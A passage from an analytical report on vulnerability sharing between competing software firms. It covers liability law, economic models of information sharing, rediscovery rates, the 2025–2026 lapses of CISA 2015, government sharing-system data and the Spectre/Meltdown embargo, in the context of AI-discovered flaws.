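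California law lets each affected consumer claim $100 to $750 per incident if thieves steal unencrypted personal information because a business failed to maintain reasonable security, as Simon and colleagues note. If B holds the data itself, a breach of 100,000 Californians' records could cost it $10 million to $75 million. If the product runs on a customer's machines, the consumers are more likely to sue the customer, who will then seek compensation from B.

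The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. It requires manufacturers to fix flaws without delay and to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one. The reporting duty began in September 2026. If B sells in Europe and A's email mentions signs of an attack, B may have a day to report. That deadline doesn't apply if A has found a flaw but no signs of an attack.

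### What the law requires of B and what counsel adds

Lawyers advise clients to do more than the law requires, because a lawsuit is expensive even when the client wins. For day 5 onward, the table separates what the law requires of B from what lawyers would advise, assuming that nobody has exploited the flaw yet.

| Subject | What the law requires | What cautious counsel would add |
|---|---|---|
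| Form 8-K | Nothing, unless B finds unauthorised use | Search the logs at once and record the result |
| Regulation FD | Nothing, if B tells only its engineers and A's | Get a written embargo before telling a pool or a large customer |
| Filings and website | Correct any statement the flaw makes misleading | Have the people who write the filings read A's report |
| Share trading | No trading by insiders if the flaw is material | Stop trading, including B's own share buybacks, by everyone who knows |
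| Customers | Reasonable care, and sometimes a warning | Set a deadline that B can meet and document each step |

The SEC supports some of this advice, suggesting that companies consider restricting trading while they investigate an incident, according to Proskauer's *SEC Issues Updated Guidance on Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures*. But restricting trading by everyone who knows of a flaw gives a company good reason to tell as few people as possible. B's general counsel may also want to approve every reply to A. The law doesn't require that approval, and it slows down a conversation that engineers could finish in an afternoon.

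### How AI discovery may move the standard of care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. AI lowers the burden of finding flaws. It also raises the probability of harm, because attackers can search just as easily and can build exploits from patches within hours. Both changes strengthen the case for holding companies responsible for flaws that were once excusable.

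Hand also held, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that tugboat owners were negligent for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, though most of the industry didn't carry them either. Simon and colleagues expect plaintiffs to use AI tools in much the same way, as evidence of what now counts as "reasonable" security. Writing about Europe and the UK, they doubt that patch cycles measured in weeks "rather than minutes" will still be enough. Their memorandum is a law firm's general commentary and cites no ruling on either point.

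The argument that companies should use AI to find flaws is more persuasive than the argument that they should fix them within minutes. Radio sets were cheap and gave a usable warning, whereas an AI search may produce hundreds of candidate flaws that engineers have to check. The $25 cost of the search that found the WordPress flaw doesn't include that labour or the cost of searches that found nothing. Companies without access to a restricted model such as Mythos can say that the best tool wasn't available to them. A court that required a patch within minutes would also demand the kind of haste that got CrowdStrike sued. Courts are more likely to expect companies to run widely available models on their own code and to fix confirmed severe flaws in days or a few weeks, starting with those that attackers can reach easily.

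When firm A finds a flaw in a product made by its competitor, firm B, A's report can at present turn an excusable flaw into a documented failure. A small vendor with two engineers and a long queue may therefore prefer that A not report it. But B would gain less from not being told if a customer's lawyer could hire an expert to show that an ordinary model finds the flaw in an afternoon, because a court might then decide that B should have known about it before A's report.

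## Economic models and measurements of vulnerability sharing

Antitrust law, contracts and disclosure duties can all discourage A from warning B and C. Economists have asked whether companies would share security information without these barriers. Two models from the early 2000s give different answers, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about customers.

### Two models of sharing between companies

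*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each protect one set of data. Each company chooses its security spending to minimise its own total cost, which is that spending plus its expected loss from a breach. More spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If a company shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other company.

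As an invented example, suppose two companies would each spend $10 on security if they worked alone. Once they share information, each dollar one company spends protects the other as much as 50 cents of the other's own spending. In the simplest version of the model, each company then cuts its spending until its own spending plus half of its partner's equals $10. Both end up spending about $6.67, because 6.67 + 3.33 = 10. They are as secure as before, and each saves a third of its budget.

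In the general version of the model, sharing can raise or lower security, but it always lowers each company's total cost if someone can make both companies share. In one of the paper's examples, a company's spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. Its total cost still falls because the saving is larger than the extra expected loss.

In Gordon and colleagues' model, two companies each decide how much to share, and the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. If company A shares more, company B can spend less on its own security, so B has less worth sharing in return. Both would be better off if both shared, but each does better by withholding information, whatever the other does.

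This result doesn't depend on lawsuits or commercial rivalry. The model assumes that a breach at one company doesn't change the other's profits. The paper notes that a company would have a further reason to withhold information if its profits rose when a rival suffered a breach. This may apply to A, B and C, which sell competing products. The paper analyses a remedy in which an industry body charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and pays each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under full sharing. Every company would then care about its partners' breaches as much as its own. The scheme seems hard to put into practice, because the body would have to know what a breach would cost each member and how far spending reduces the risk.

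The prediction of no sharing is probably too pessimistic for security teams, which deal with each other for years. A's engineers can stop warning B if B never warns them, and that threat can sustain cooperation that would fail if the companies dealt with each other only once. The model also concerns information that companies haven't yet paid for. Once A has found the library flaw, B can't save money by leaving the search to A. Free-riding is a bigger problem earlier, when each company decides whether to search the library.

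*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two companies with similar products that first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can drive customers away if the information leaks, but it can also increase sales of both products, because customers trust them more when they know the companies cooperate on security. When this benefit is large enough, each company responds to the other's increased sharing or spending by increasing its own, instead of free-riding.

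In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, companies share more when their products are close substitutes, because better security lets them avoid some of the price-cutting that close rivals would otherwise do. That reason might raise antitrust concerns, but the model also shows that sharing increases the combined benefit to companies and customers.

The companies still share too little because neither considers the benefits to its rival and the public. A body that set its members' sharing levels jointly would come closer to the best outcome but not reach it. If it also helped its members collude on prices, customers would buy less and the public would be worse off. The paper therefore calls for legislation that lets companies coordinate their sharing but not their prices. CISA 2015 came close to this ten years later.

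The optimistic result depends on how customers react. If cooperation made them warier of both products, neither company in the model would share anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive when a company's security costs grow with its sales. In that case, A's information lowers B's costs, so B can undercut A.

The assumption about customers fits a public scheme better than a private warning. A bank choosing software can see that a supplier belongs to a pool such as Athena, but it won't learn that A emailed B and C on day 6, because the embargo keeps the email secret. A therefore gains little customer goodwill from the email, and its position is closer to the one in the 2003 model. Both papers are theoretical and end by calling for rigorous empirical studies of sharing organisations.

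### What publication does to patch times

When one firm warns another about a flaw, the warning does the most good if the recipient acts on it, and the sender's main means of pressure is to publish the flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated how vendors respond to publication. It combined records from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Vendors learned of some flaws privately and of others only when they became public, so the paper could compare how quickly they patched each kind.

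Publication brought the patch forward by about 35 days. In a conference version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) had estimated that instant publication brought it forward by almost 29 days and made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster, and flaws that CERT/CC had not handled more slowly. The 2006 paper suggests that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis. If so, vendors may respond faster to a report from a trusted intermediary than to one from a stranger or a competitor.

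The estimate may be biased because the flaws that became public early weren't chosen at random and may have differed in ways that also affected how quickly vendors fixed them. The data also come from the early 2000s, when attackers needed far longer to turn a published flaw into an attack. A patch that arrives 35 days sooner helps less if criminals can use the details within hours. The study measured what happened after publication, whereas most finders now report flaws privately with a deadline and hope the vendor meets it. The results support the idea that vendors respond to pressure, but they don't show whether a deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days is best.

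How quickly a vendor patches a flaw depends partly on competition. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affect many vendors with flaws that affect only a few. It found that a vendor's patching time depended on how many of its direct competitors had the same flaw, and also on how many companies in other markets had it. A firm that warns its competitors about a shared flaw therefore changes the competitive pressure to patch, both for them and for itself.

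The evidence is less clear on whether open-source projects fix flaws faster than commercial vendors. The 2006 study found that they did, but *Is open source security a myth*, which compared 17 widely used open-source and closed-source packages, found no significant difference. The running example gives no reason to expect the library's maintainers to be quicker than B.

In 2026, a shortage of people may delay fixes more than a lack of pressure does. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November, and PHP's security team took 58 days to release patches after Wiz's report. A deadline can move a flaw to the top of a vendor's list, but it can't help much when every flaw on the list has one, unless the finder also sends a tested patch.

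### How soon somebody else finds the same flaw

If A keeps the library flaw to itself, the flaw stays secret only until someone else rediscovers it. Two 2017 studies measured how often that happens and got very different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart's study for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, examined 207 zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the vendor) from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year (according to CyberScoop), and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw survived 6.9 years before it became public.

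*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports in the records of four software projects. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and treated a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws examined | Flaws reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
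| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The studies' results differ largely because they examined different flaws. RAND's collection consisted of flaws that skilled researchers had kept private and built attacks around, so it probably contained many that were hard to find. Many people search the code of Chrome, Android and Firefox, often with similar tools and for a reward, so vendors receive duplicate reports of flaws that many people can find.

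The studies also differed in how they counted rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only when the flaw surfaced in public. They would have needed to see every other private collection, including those of criminals and intelligence agencies, to know the true rate. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates only between the first report and the patch, because few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. A vendor that patches slowly therefore collects more duplicates. Both methods miss an attacker who finds a flaw and tells nobody, so both probably understate the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw, which is the chance that matters most to B's and C's customers.

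The records are weakest for shared libraries, where A's problem lies. OpenSSL was the only library in the 2017 sample, and its 3.5% rediscovery rate is based on only two rediscovered flaws. In 2014, a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a severe flaw that had been in OpenSSL's code for years, within days of each other. The data omits this well-known rediscovery because OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

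### Turning a yearly rate into the risk during an embargo

If a constant share *r* of secret flaws is rediscovered each year, the chance that somebody rediscovers a given flaw within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance within 90 days (*t* of about 0.25) is about 1.4%.

Now suppose AI makes the underlying rate of discovery ten times as high. Waiting 90 days then carries the same risk as waiting 900 days did before, and the chance rises to about 13.5%. Over a year it would be about 44%, not the 57% that multiplying by ten would give, because each flaw can be rediscovered for the first time only once. The tenfold increase is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

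| Time since the first find | Constant 5.7% a year | Ten times the underlying rate | RAND, measured | Chrome, measured | Android, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 4.7% | – | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 13.5% | 0.87% | – | – |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 44% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 21.9% |
| 14 years | 56% | almost 100% | 40% | – | – |

The constant-rate formula fits the data poorly. It overestimates the rediscovery of RAND's flaws at both 90 days and 14 years, and each of those measurements implies a yearly rate of roughly 3.5%. It fits the browser and phone data even worse. More than 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report, and for Chrome the most arrived in the first week. In that kind of software, the chance of rediscovery within 30 days was already higher in 2017 than in the tenfold scenario.

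This affects how much the shorter deadlines that Anthropic and Google are adopting will help. If the rediscovery rate is constant over time, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of rediscovery by about two-thirds. That would offset a tripling of the rate due to AI, while a tenfold increase would require a nine-day embargo. But if most rediscoveries happen in the first few weeks, as they did for Chrome, a 30-day deadline comes too late to avoid most of them. Warning B and C early may then protect their customers better than publishing sooner.

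AI may have raised the early risk in particular. The formula assumes that people search independently, but two companies that run the same model on the same library don't. Herr and colleagues had a similar problem with ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for crashing Chrome with junk data. They discarded cases in which the system had found the same flaw twice, but kept those in which the system and an outsider had both found it. They also argued that attackers are more likely to have a tool that anyone can get, and there are AI models that anyone can rent.

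The overlapping discoveries that Anthropic, Stenberg and Garrity noted in 2026 support the same conclusion but don't give a rate of overlap. Calculating one requires knowing how many flaws somebody was holding and for how long. Chainguard's Athena pool could perhaps supply those figures, since it removes duplicates from its members' submissions.

The difference between the two rates matters more when a company holds many flaws at once. If all of the roughly 4,460 unpatched flaws in Anthropic's November count were real, a 1.4% rate would mean about 64 rediscoveries over the next 90 days, and a 13.5% rate would mean about 600.

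### When a legal shield changes the decision

Neither economic model includes the risk of being sued for sharing. A simple rule that adds this risk is that a company shares a flaw when its gain from sharing, *g*, is greater than its legal risk, *L*, plus the competitive advantage it gives up, *d*. The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| *g* | *L* | *d* | Without legal protection | If a shield removes *L* |
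|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 is less than 6, so it stays silent | 5 is more than 4, so it shares |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 is less than 6, so it stays silent | 3 is less than 4, so it stays silent |

The shield changes the decision only if the gain lies between *d* and *d* + *L*, here between 4 and 6. Suppose a company has many findings, and the gain from sharing them is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The shield raises the proportion it shares from 40% (those with a gain above 6) to 60% (those with a gain above 4). If the advantage it gave up by sharing were 9 instead of 4, the shield would raise sharing only from 0 to 10%. The same statute could therefore increase sharing much more in some markets than in others.

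A liability shield that removes only part of the legal risk may not change a company's decision to share. CISA 2015 leaves contracts in force, so if a confidentiality clause accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units of legal risk, the company in the first row still faces a total cost of 5.5 against a gain of 5. For sharing to be worthwhile, the contract would have to change as well as the law.

The values also differ between A's two flaws. A runs B's product in its own offices, so it gains directly when B fixes the flaw in that product. A gains less from warning B and C about the library, mainly the hope that they will return the favour, and it gives up the head start it would otherwise have on its own update. That head start is worth the most between day 6 and day 29.

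Rediscovery by a competitor makes the head start less valuable. If there is an even chance that B will find the library flaw by itself right away, the expected advantage from silence falls from 4 to about 2. The company in the first row would then share without any legal protection, because 5 is more than 2 + 2. Rediscovery by an attacker has a less clear effect. It could hurt B and C and send their customers to A, but A ships the same library and could be attacked on the same day.

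None of these studies isolates the effect of legal protection on sharing. The 2003 model includes losses from breaches but not from lawsuits. Gal-Or and Ghose mention that companies worry about liability for information they share in good faith, but their main model has no term for it. The other studies measure how fast vendors patch and how often finders overlap. Companies' silence is not evidence of the effect either, because both rows of the table start with that silence. A test would require legal risk to change while rivalry between companies stays much the same. The lapse of CISA 2015 in autumn 2025 came close to meeting that condition.

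## What firms say stops them, and what sharing records show

Congress let CISA 2015 lapse twice, so for 45 days between October 2025 and February 2026 companies shared security information without the law's legal protection. Trade groups and law firms had long said that sharing depends on that protection. The lapses provide a rough test of their claim, as do the government's records of who used its sharing system during the decade when the protection was in force.

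### What firms and their advisers say

In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that antitrust advice was holding some companies back from sharing. The agencies had no obvious motive to exaggerate how much the law they enforce deterred companies, but they were passing on what companies had told them. Their finding is good evidence that legal advice blocked some warnings in 2014. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because 20 months after the finding Congress created an antitrust exemption for this kind of sharing.

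More recently, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, described a similar caution when it testified that it takes a conservative approach to antitrust. Its testimony was about rivals that copy a model by training on its answers. Companies that share information about such copying may have to discuss particular customers and accounts, which is riskier under antitrust law than sharing an input that crashes a program. The forum's members would also benefit from a broader antitrust exemption. Still, the testimony suggests that AI developers stop short of what the law allows, and their lawyers may well be just as cautious about software flaws.

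Trade associations make the strongest claims. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November 2026 to renew CISA 2015 for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large US companies, led the letter, and the other signatories included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and groups from aviation, telecommunications and technology. They wrote that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws at machine speed, and that how fast defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides".

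The groups' members give up nothing for that certainty. A company would want the act's protections whether they increased sharing by 50% or by 1%, so the signatures are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

Some of the same groups had written to Congress before the act's previous deadline, 30 September 2026. In Business Roundtable's *Multi-Association CISA 2015 CR Letter*, 23 associations, including groups representing hotels, retailers, banks and power companies, warned that another interruption could force companies to "pause or reassess information-sharing relationships". The act had already lapsed twice by then, but the associations gave no example of a company that had paused. A company that stopped warning others would have little reason to say so publicly, though lobbyists usually cite a good example when they have one.

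The associations had a stronger case about Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse. They wrote that the administration had made clear that the programme depends on CISA 2015. That is plausible, because several of the act's protections apply only to information that companies give the government, but it doesn't show whether one firm would share a vulnerability directly with a competitor.

Law firms also have an interest, since legal uncertainty brings them work. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by lawyers at Wiley Rein, credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. It cites Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, who said in October 2025 that the bureau could not have contained the intruders so well if the telecoms industry hadn't invited the bureau's technical teams in. Leatherman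 was praising the companies, not the statute, and companies that go straight to the FBI don't get the act's bar on lawsuits. The episode may equally show that companies under attack will cooperate without the strongest protection.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has the least to gain. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) draws on interviews with people in government, industry and universities, and on a meeting of experts that lasted several days. Multiple experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. They also listed the cost of AI security tools, a shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems.

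*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the audit, reports that the experts considered uncertainty over liability a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. That information, such as how a tool fails or how somebody misused it, is different from a flaw that the tool finds in a library. The definitions in CISA 2015 cover the flaw much more clearly, so a lawyer might reasonably worry about sharing information about the tool but not about sharing the flaw. The experts were giving opinions, and some of them came from the industry that wants liability protection.

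### How legal fear ranks against other obstacles

Statements like these don't show whether legal fear matters more than other obstacles, because a trade group asked about the law will focus on it. Surveys that let respondents choose among several obstacles are more useful, but there are few, and the two most relevant predate today's AI models.

In 2010 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, asked people who worked in or with information-sharing groups to rate what helped and hindered sharing. They rated poor-quality information, the risk to a company's reputation and bad management as the biggest barriers. They thought that many of the barriers in the academic literature mattered little in practice.

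Legal fear was far more prominent in a 2016 survey of security researchers by a working group that the US Commerce Department convened. Sixty percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Half of those who had disclosed a flaw in some other way blamed frustrated expectations, mostly about communication. So unresponsive vendors were a large part of the problem even for people with real grounds to fear a lawsuit.

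The surveys probably differ because they reached different people. ENISA's participants were already involved in sharing groups, where members have settled the legal terms and know each other, so the survey probably missed anyone who had stayed out for legal reasons. Many of the researchers worked alone and were approaching companies that had never invited them to look for vulnerabilities.

When A reports the flaw in B's product, it is in the researcher's position, and a licence may forbid the testing. When it warns B and C about the library, it is closer to a member of a sharing group, and ENISA's results suggest that A's engineers would worry more about sending a false alarm or embarrassing the company.

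### Forty-five days without the shield

The act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. The bill that ended a federal government shutdown revived the act when it became law on 12 November, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.

| Dates | Status of CISA 2015 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 September 2025 | In force | Nearly ten years |
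| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed | 42 days |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | 80 days |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed | 3 days |
| From 3 February 2026 | In force, first until 30 September and now until 11 December | – |

The second gap covered a weekend and a Monday.

Congress had not renewed the act again by early December because of a Senate dispute over an unrelated speech provision. On 8 December, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the government was worried it didn't know enough about mounting threats, and that the problem could get worse if the act expired. The shield had by then been in force for ten months without a break, so a lapse wasn't what was keeping companies from telling the government more.

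### What people predicted and what happened

The Congressional Research Service wrote that if the act lapsed, companies "may be less willing to share" with each other and the government, and that the market in which companies sell security services to one another might collapse without the act's explicit authorisations. A law firm's update, Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, warned more mildly that sharing "may be chilled". Some people in the industry predicted in 2025 that sharing would fall by 80% or more.

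The most direct report of what followed comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about attacks. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His remark is more believable because he favours renewing the act and could have helped that cause by describing a collapse.

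Daniel's remark is limited evidence, because he was speaking in October 2026 about the whole year since the original expiry, and the act was in force for about 88% of that time. The alliance's members had agreed to share long before the lapse, and they mostly exchange information about attackers, not unpublished flaws in each other's products. Anyone who runs a sharing organisation would also be reluctant to announce that its members were sharing less.

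Daniel did think that the act's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. This makes sense, because a company that has never shared has to ask its lawyers for the first time, and in December 2025 the statute was due to expire in less than two months. Two companies that have exchanged warnings for years already have a written agreement, lawyers who approved it and engineers who know each other.

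In March 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act*, blaming the cycle of expiry and short extensions for undermining the certainty that companies need. If that is right, much of the harm happens while the act is in force, and comparing lapsed days with protected days would miss it.

Newcomers may matter more for sharing AI-discovered flaws than they did for older kinds of sharing. A small software company that runs a model on its own code for the first time may find a severe flaw in a library that hundreds of other companies use, without belonging to any alliance or knowing anyone at those companies. Sharing by such companies could decline without the head of an established group noticing.

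Morrison Foerster told clients that the expiry had "quietly reshaped" how organisations should approach sharing threat intelligence. This is evidence that lawyers reopened the question, but it is unknown how many clients then stopped sharing.

The forecast of an 80% fall looks wrong for established groups, at least over a six-week gap. The milder predictions remain possible, partly because a claim like "may be chilled" is hard to disprove. The market for security services did not collapse either, but customers with one-year contracts had little reason to cancel over so short a gap.

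### Why the lapses measure so little

Changes in rare events are hard to detect in six weeks. Suppose A warns competitors about ten flaws a year. In 42 days it would send about 1.15 warnings on average, with a 32% chance of sending none. If the lapse halved A's sharing, that chance would rise to 56%. If A sent no warnings in October 2025, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the lapse had reduced its sharing.

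A hundred companies like A would send about 115 warnings in the same six weeks, and a drop by half, to about 58, would be obvious. So the first lapse was long enough to detect a large effect if somebody had been counting across many companies. The three-day lapse was too short, because a hundred companies would normally send about eight warnings in that time, and a drop to four could easily be chance, especially over a weekend.

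CISA 2015 doesn't require companies to report what they tell each other, so the government has no record of private sharing before, during or after the law's lapses. Anthropic's public count, the fullest record of AI-discovered flaws in open-source code, covers reports to maintainers but not warnings to other companies that ship the same code.

Companies also had reason to expect Congress to restore the protections retroactively. Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill during the shutdown that would have done so, and the February 2026 renewal did. In the invented example used earlier, the company with a gain of 5, a head start worth 4 and a legal risk of 2 stayed silent. If it thinks there is a 75% chance of retroactive protection, the legal risk falls to 0.5 and it shares, because the gain of 5 exceeds the combined 4.5 for the head start and the risk. It would still stay silent if it believed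 the act had expired permanently. A brief lapse might therefore have little effect on sharing when companies expect renewal, even if permanent expiry would have a large one.

The first lapse also began on the day the government shut down. The cyber agency had planned to furlough about two-thirds of its staff, so a company that sent it fewer reports in October 2025 may have done so because it expected nobody to read them. Staffing also makes the later record harder to interpret. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was issuing fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the national database of published flaws, had begun adding context to only some of those flaws. Daniel attributed both changes to cuts in staff and money, though someone looking only at the dates might have blamed the lapse.

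A comparison group could have separated these causes, but no one seems to have used one. One option would be information that the act probably never protected, such as tricks that make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. If companies had shared fewer software flaws during the lapse but as many chatbot tricks as before, the loss of legal protection would be a likely explanation. If they had shared less of both, a likely explanation would be the shutdown or something else.

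The biggest problem with using the two lapses as evidence about AI-discovered flaws is that both ended before companies began to find these flaws by the thousand. Project Glasswing and Gold Eagle both started after February 2026, and the act has protected sharing continuously since then. Companies have not yet had to decide whether to warn rivals about a large backlog of AI findings without the act's protection, but they will if Congress lets it expire on 11 December.

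### A decade of Automated Indicator Sharing

A 2025 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, gives figures for AIS, the government's system for exchanging indicators by machine. "CISA" in the title means the cyber agency. All the figures date from years when the legal shield was fully in force.

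| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

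Total membership fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, from 304 to 105. Legal protection was the same throughout, so it can't explain the drop. Companies evidently joined in large numbers and then left for other reasons.

Fear of being sued is even less likely to explain the drop in federal members, from 52 to 18, which was also 65%. Government agencies don't need an antitrust exemption or a bar on private lawsuits to share with each other. Agencies and companies seem to have left AIS for the same reasons, though the matching percentages could be a coincidence.

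The inspector general blamed poor outreach by the cyber agency, which had no adequate strategy for recruiting and keeping members. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* gave the same explanation for the earlier years of the decline. The quality of the shared information was a problem even at the peak. DHS OIG (2022) found that the agency had made limited progress in improving it in 2019 and 2020, although membership was growing. ENISA's participants had made a similar complaint ten years earlier.

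According to the Congressional Research Service, each member also has to sign an agreement, set up a server and connect it to its own security equipment. A company that keeps getting poor indicators in return may decide the upkeep isn't worth it.

The volume of sharing depended on very few members. In 2022 it dropped by about 9 million items, roughly what one federal agency had been contributing before it stopped. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had left over security concerns. The volume recovered in 2024 because a private security platform joined in March and passed on data from its customers. That company supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all members and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies, more than 4 million in each. Everyone else combined contributed at most about 2.3 million items.

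These swings make the yearly totals nearly useless as a measure of how willing companies are to share. The tenfold rise from 2023 to 2024 came from one company that had started sharing automatically. Officials at the cyber agency told the inspector general that they expected the volume to drop if the act expired, and that they would then weigh whether AIS was worth its cost of about $1 million a month. But the volume could fall by roughly 80% if the company behind the 2024 rise left, even if every other company kept sharing as before.

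The inspector general asked members for their views and heard back from only 10 of the 135 it approached, none of them federal. The ten found AIS useful. Members who had lost interest, or whose lawyers had told them to stop sharing, were presumably less likely to answer, so legal fear could have driven out some companies without the inspector general hearing about it.

AIS shrank, but companies and agencies did not necessarily share less overall. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the inspectors general of seven federal bodies concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. People also shared by email, in written reports, on websites and face to face, and the Treasury did not use AIS to receive indicators. Some former AIS members may have moved to channels that suited them better.

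Official reviews rarely test whether the legal protections changed anyone's behaviour, because Congress mostly told the inspectors general to assess procedures, classification, privacy and barriers to sharing among agencies. GAO reported in 2023 that all seven agencies had written the policies the act requires, but an agency can do that even if companies share nothing with it.

AIS is also a poor guide to how companies treat unpublished flaws. The Congressional Research Service explains that the system defines an indicator as a technical sign that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have succeeded, such as a malicious website or the activity of a known attacker. A flaw in a library that nobody has attacked yet produces no such sign, and AIS is unsuitable for embargoed flaws anyway. When A warns B and C between day 6 and day 29, it uses email or a pool such as Athena, and neither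 route adds to the figures in the table.

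## Cases of rivals handling the same flaws

Official records leave out the warnings that companies send each other privately, so the details must come from individual cases. Four cases are public enough to compare: the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, which researchers found without AI in 2017; Anthropic's Project Glasswing; the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse; and the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

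### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–2018

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. In 2017 Jann Horn, a researcher in Google's Project Zero team, found that this leaves traces from which a malicious program can read other programs' data, including passwords. Academic teams, including one at Graz University of Technology in Austria, independently found the same flaws, known as Spectre and Meltdown, before anyone had published them. Spectre affected processors from Intel, its competitor AMD and companies that use Arm's designs, while Meltdown mostly affected Intel's.

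Google warned Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, so Intel and its direct competitor AMD heard on the same day. After that, large companies generally heard before small ones. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and the biggest Linux distributors knew well before publication, while the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard in late December. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, complained on the day of publication that Intel's embargo had kept it from understanding how badly the flaws affected it. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the US government before publication, because it knew of no attacks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some large customers before publication, including Chinese companies.

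Private arrangements governed the secrecy. Google's disclosure policy gave the chipmakers 90 days, which Google extended twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January. Intel shared details under non-disclosure agreements. CISA 2015 was in force throughout and would have protected a private warning from Intel to DigitalOcean, as well as a report to the government through the approved channels. Intel said it did not tell the government because there had been no attacks, and did not cite a fear of liability.

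Much of the delay came from engineering. Nobody could replace the processors already in use, so Intel had to write new low-level code for them, and the makers of operating systems had to change how they separate ordinary programs from the system's core. But the agreements slowed this work unnecessarily. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained in 2018 that Intel wouldn't let the main Linux distributors talk to each other, so each worked on the fixes alone.

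The embargo also gave its members a commercial advantage. Google began protecting its cloud in September 2017 and had finished by December, so it could reassure customers on the day the news broke, which DigitalOcean could not do. There is no public evidence that Google or Amazon asked Intel to exclude smaller competitors. Intel had ordinary reasons to keep the group small and start with its largest customers, but the excluded companies were equally exposed whatever the reason.

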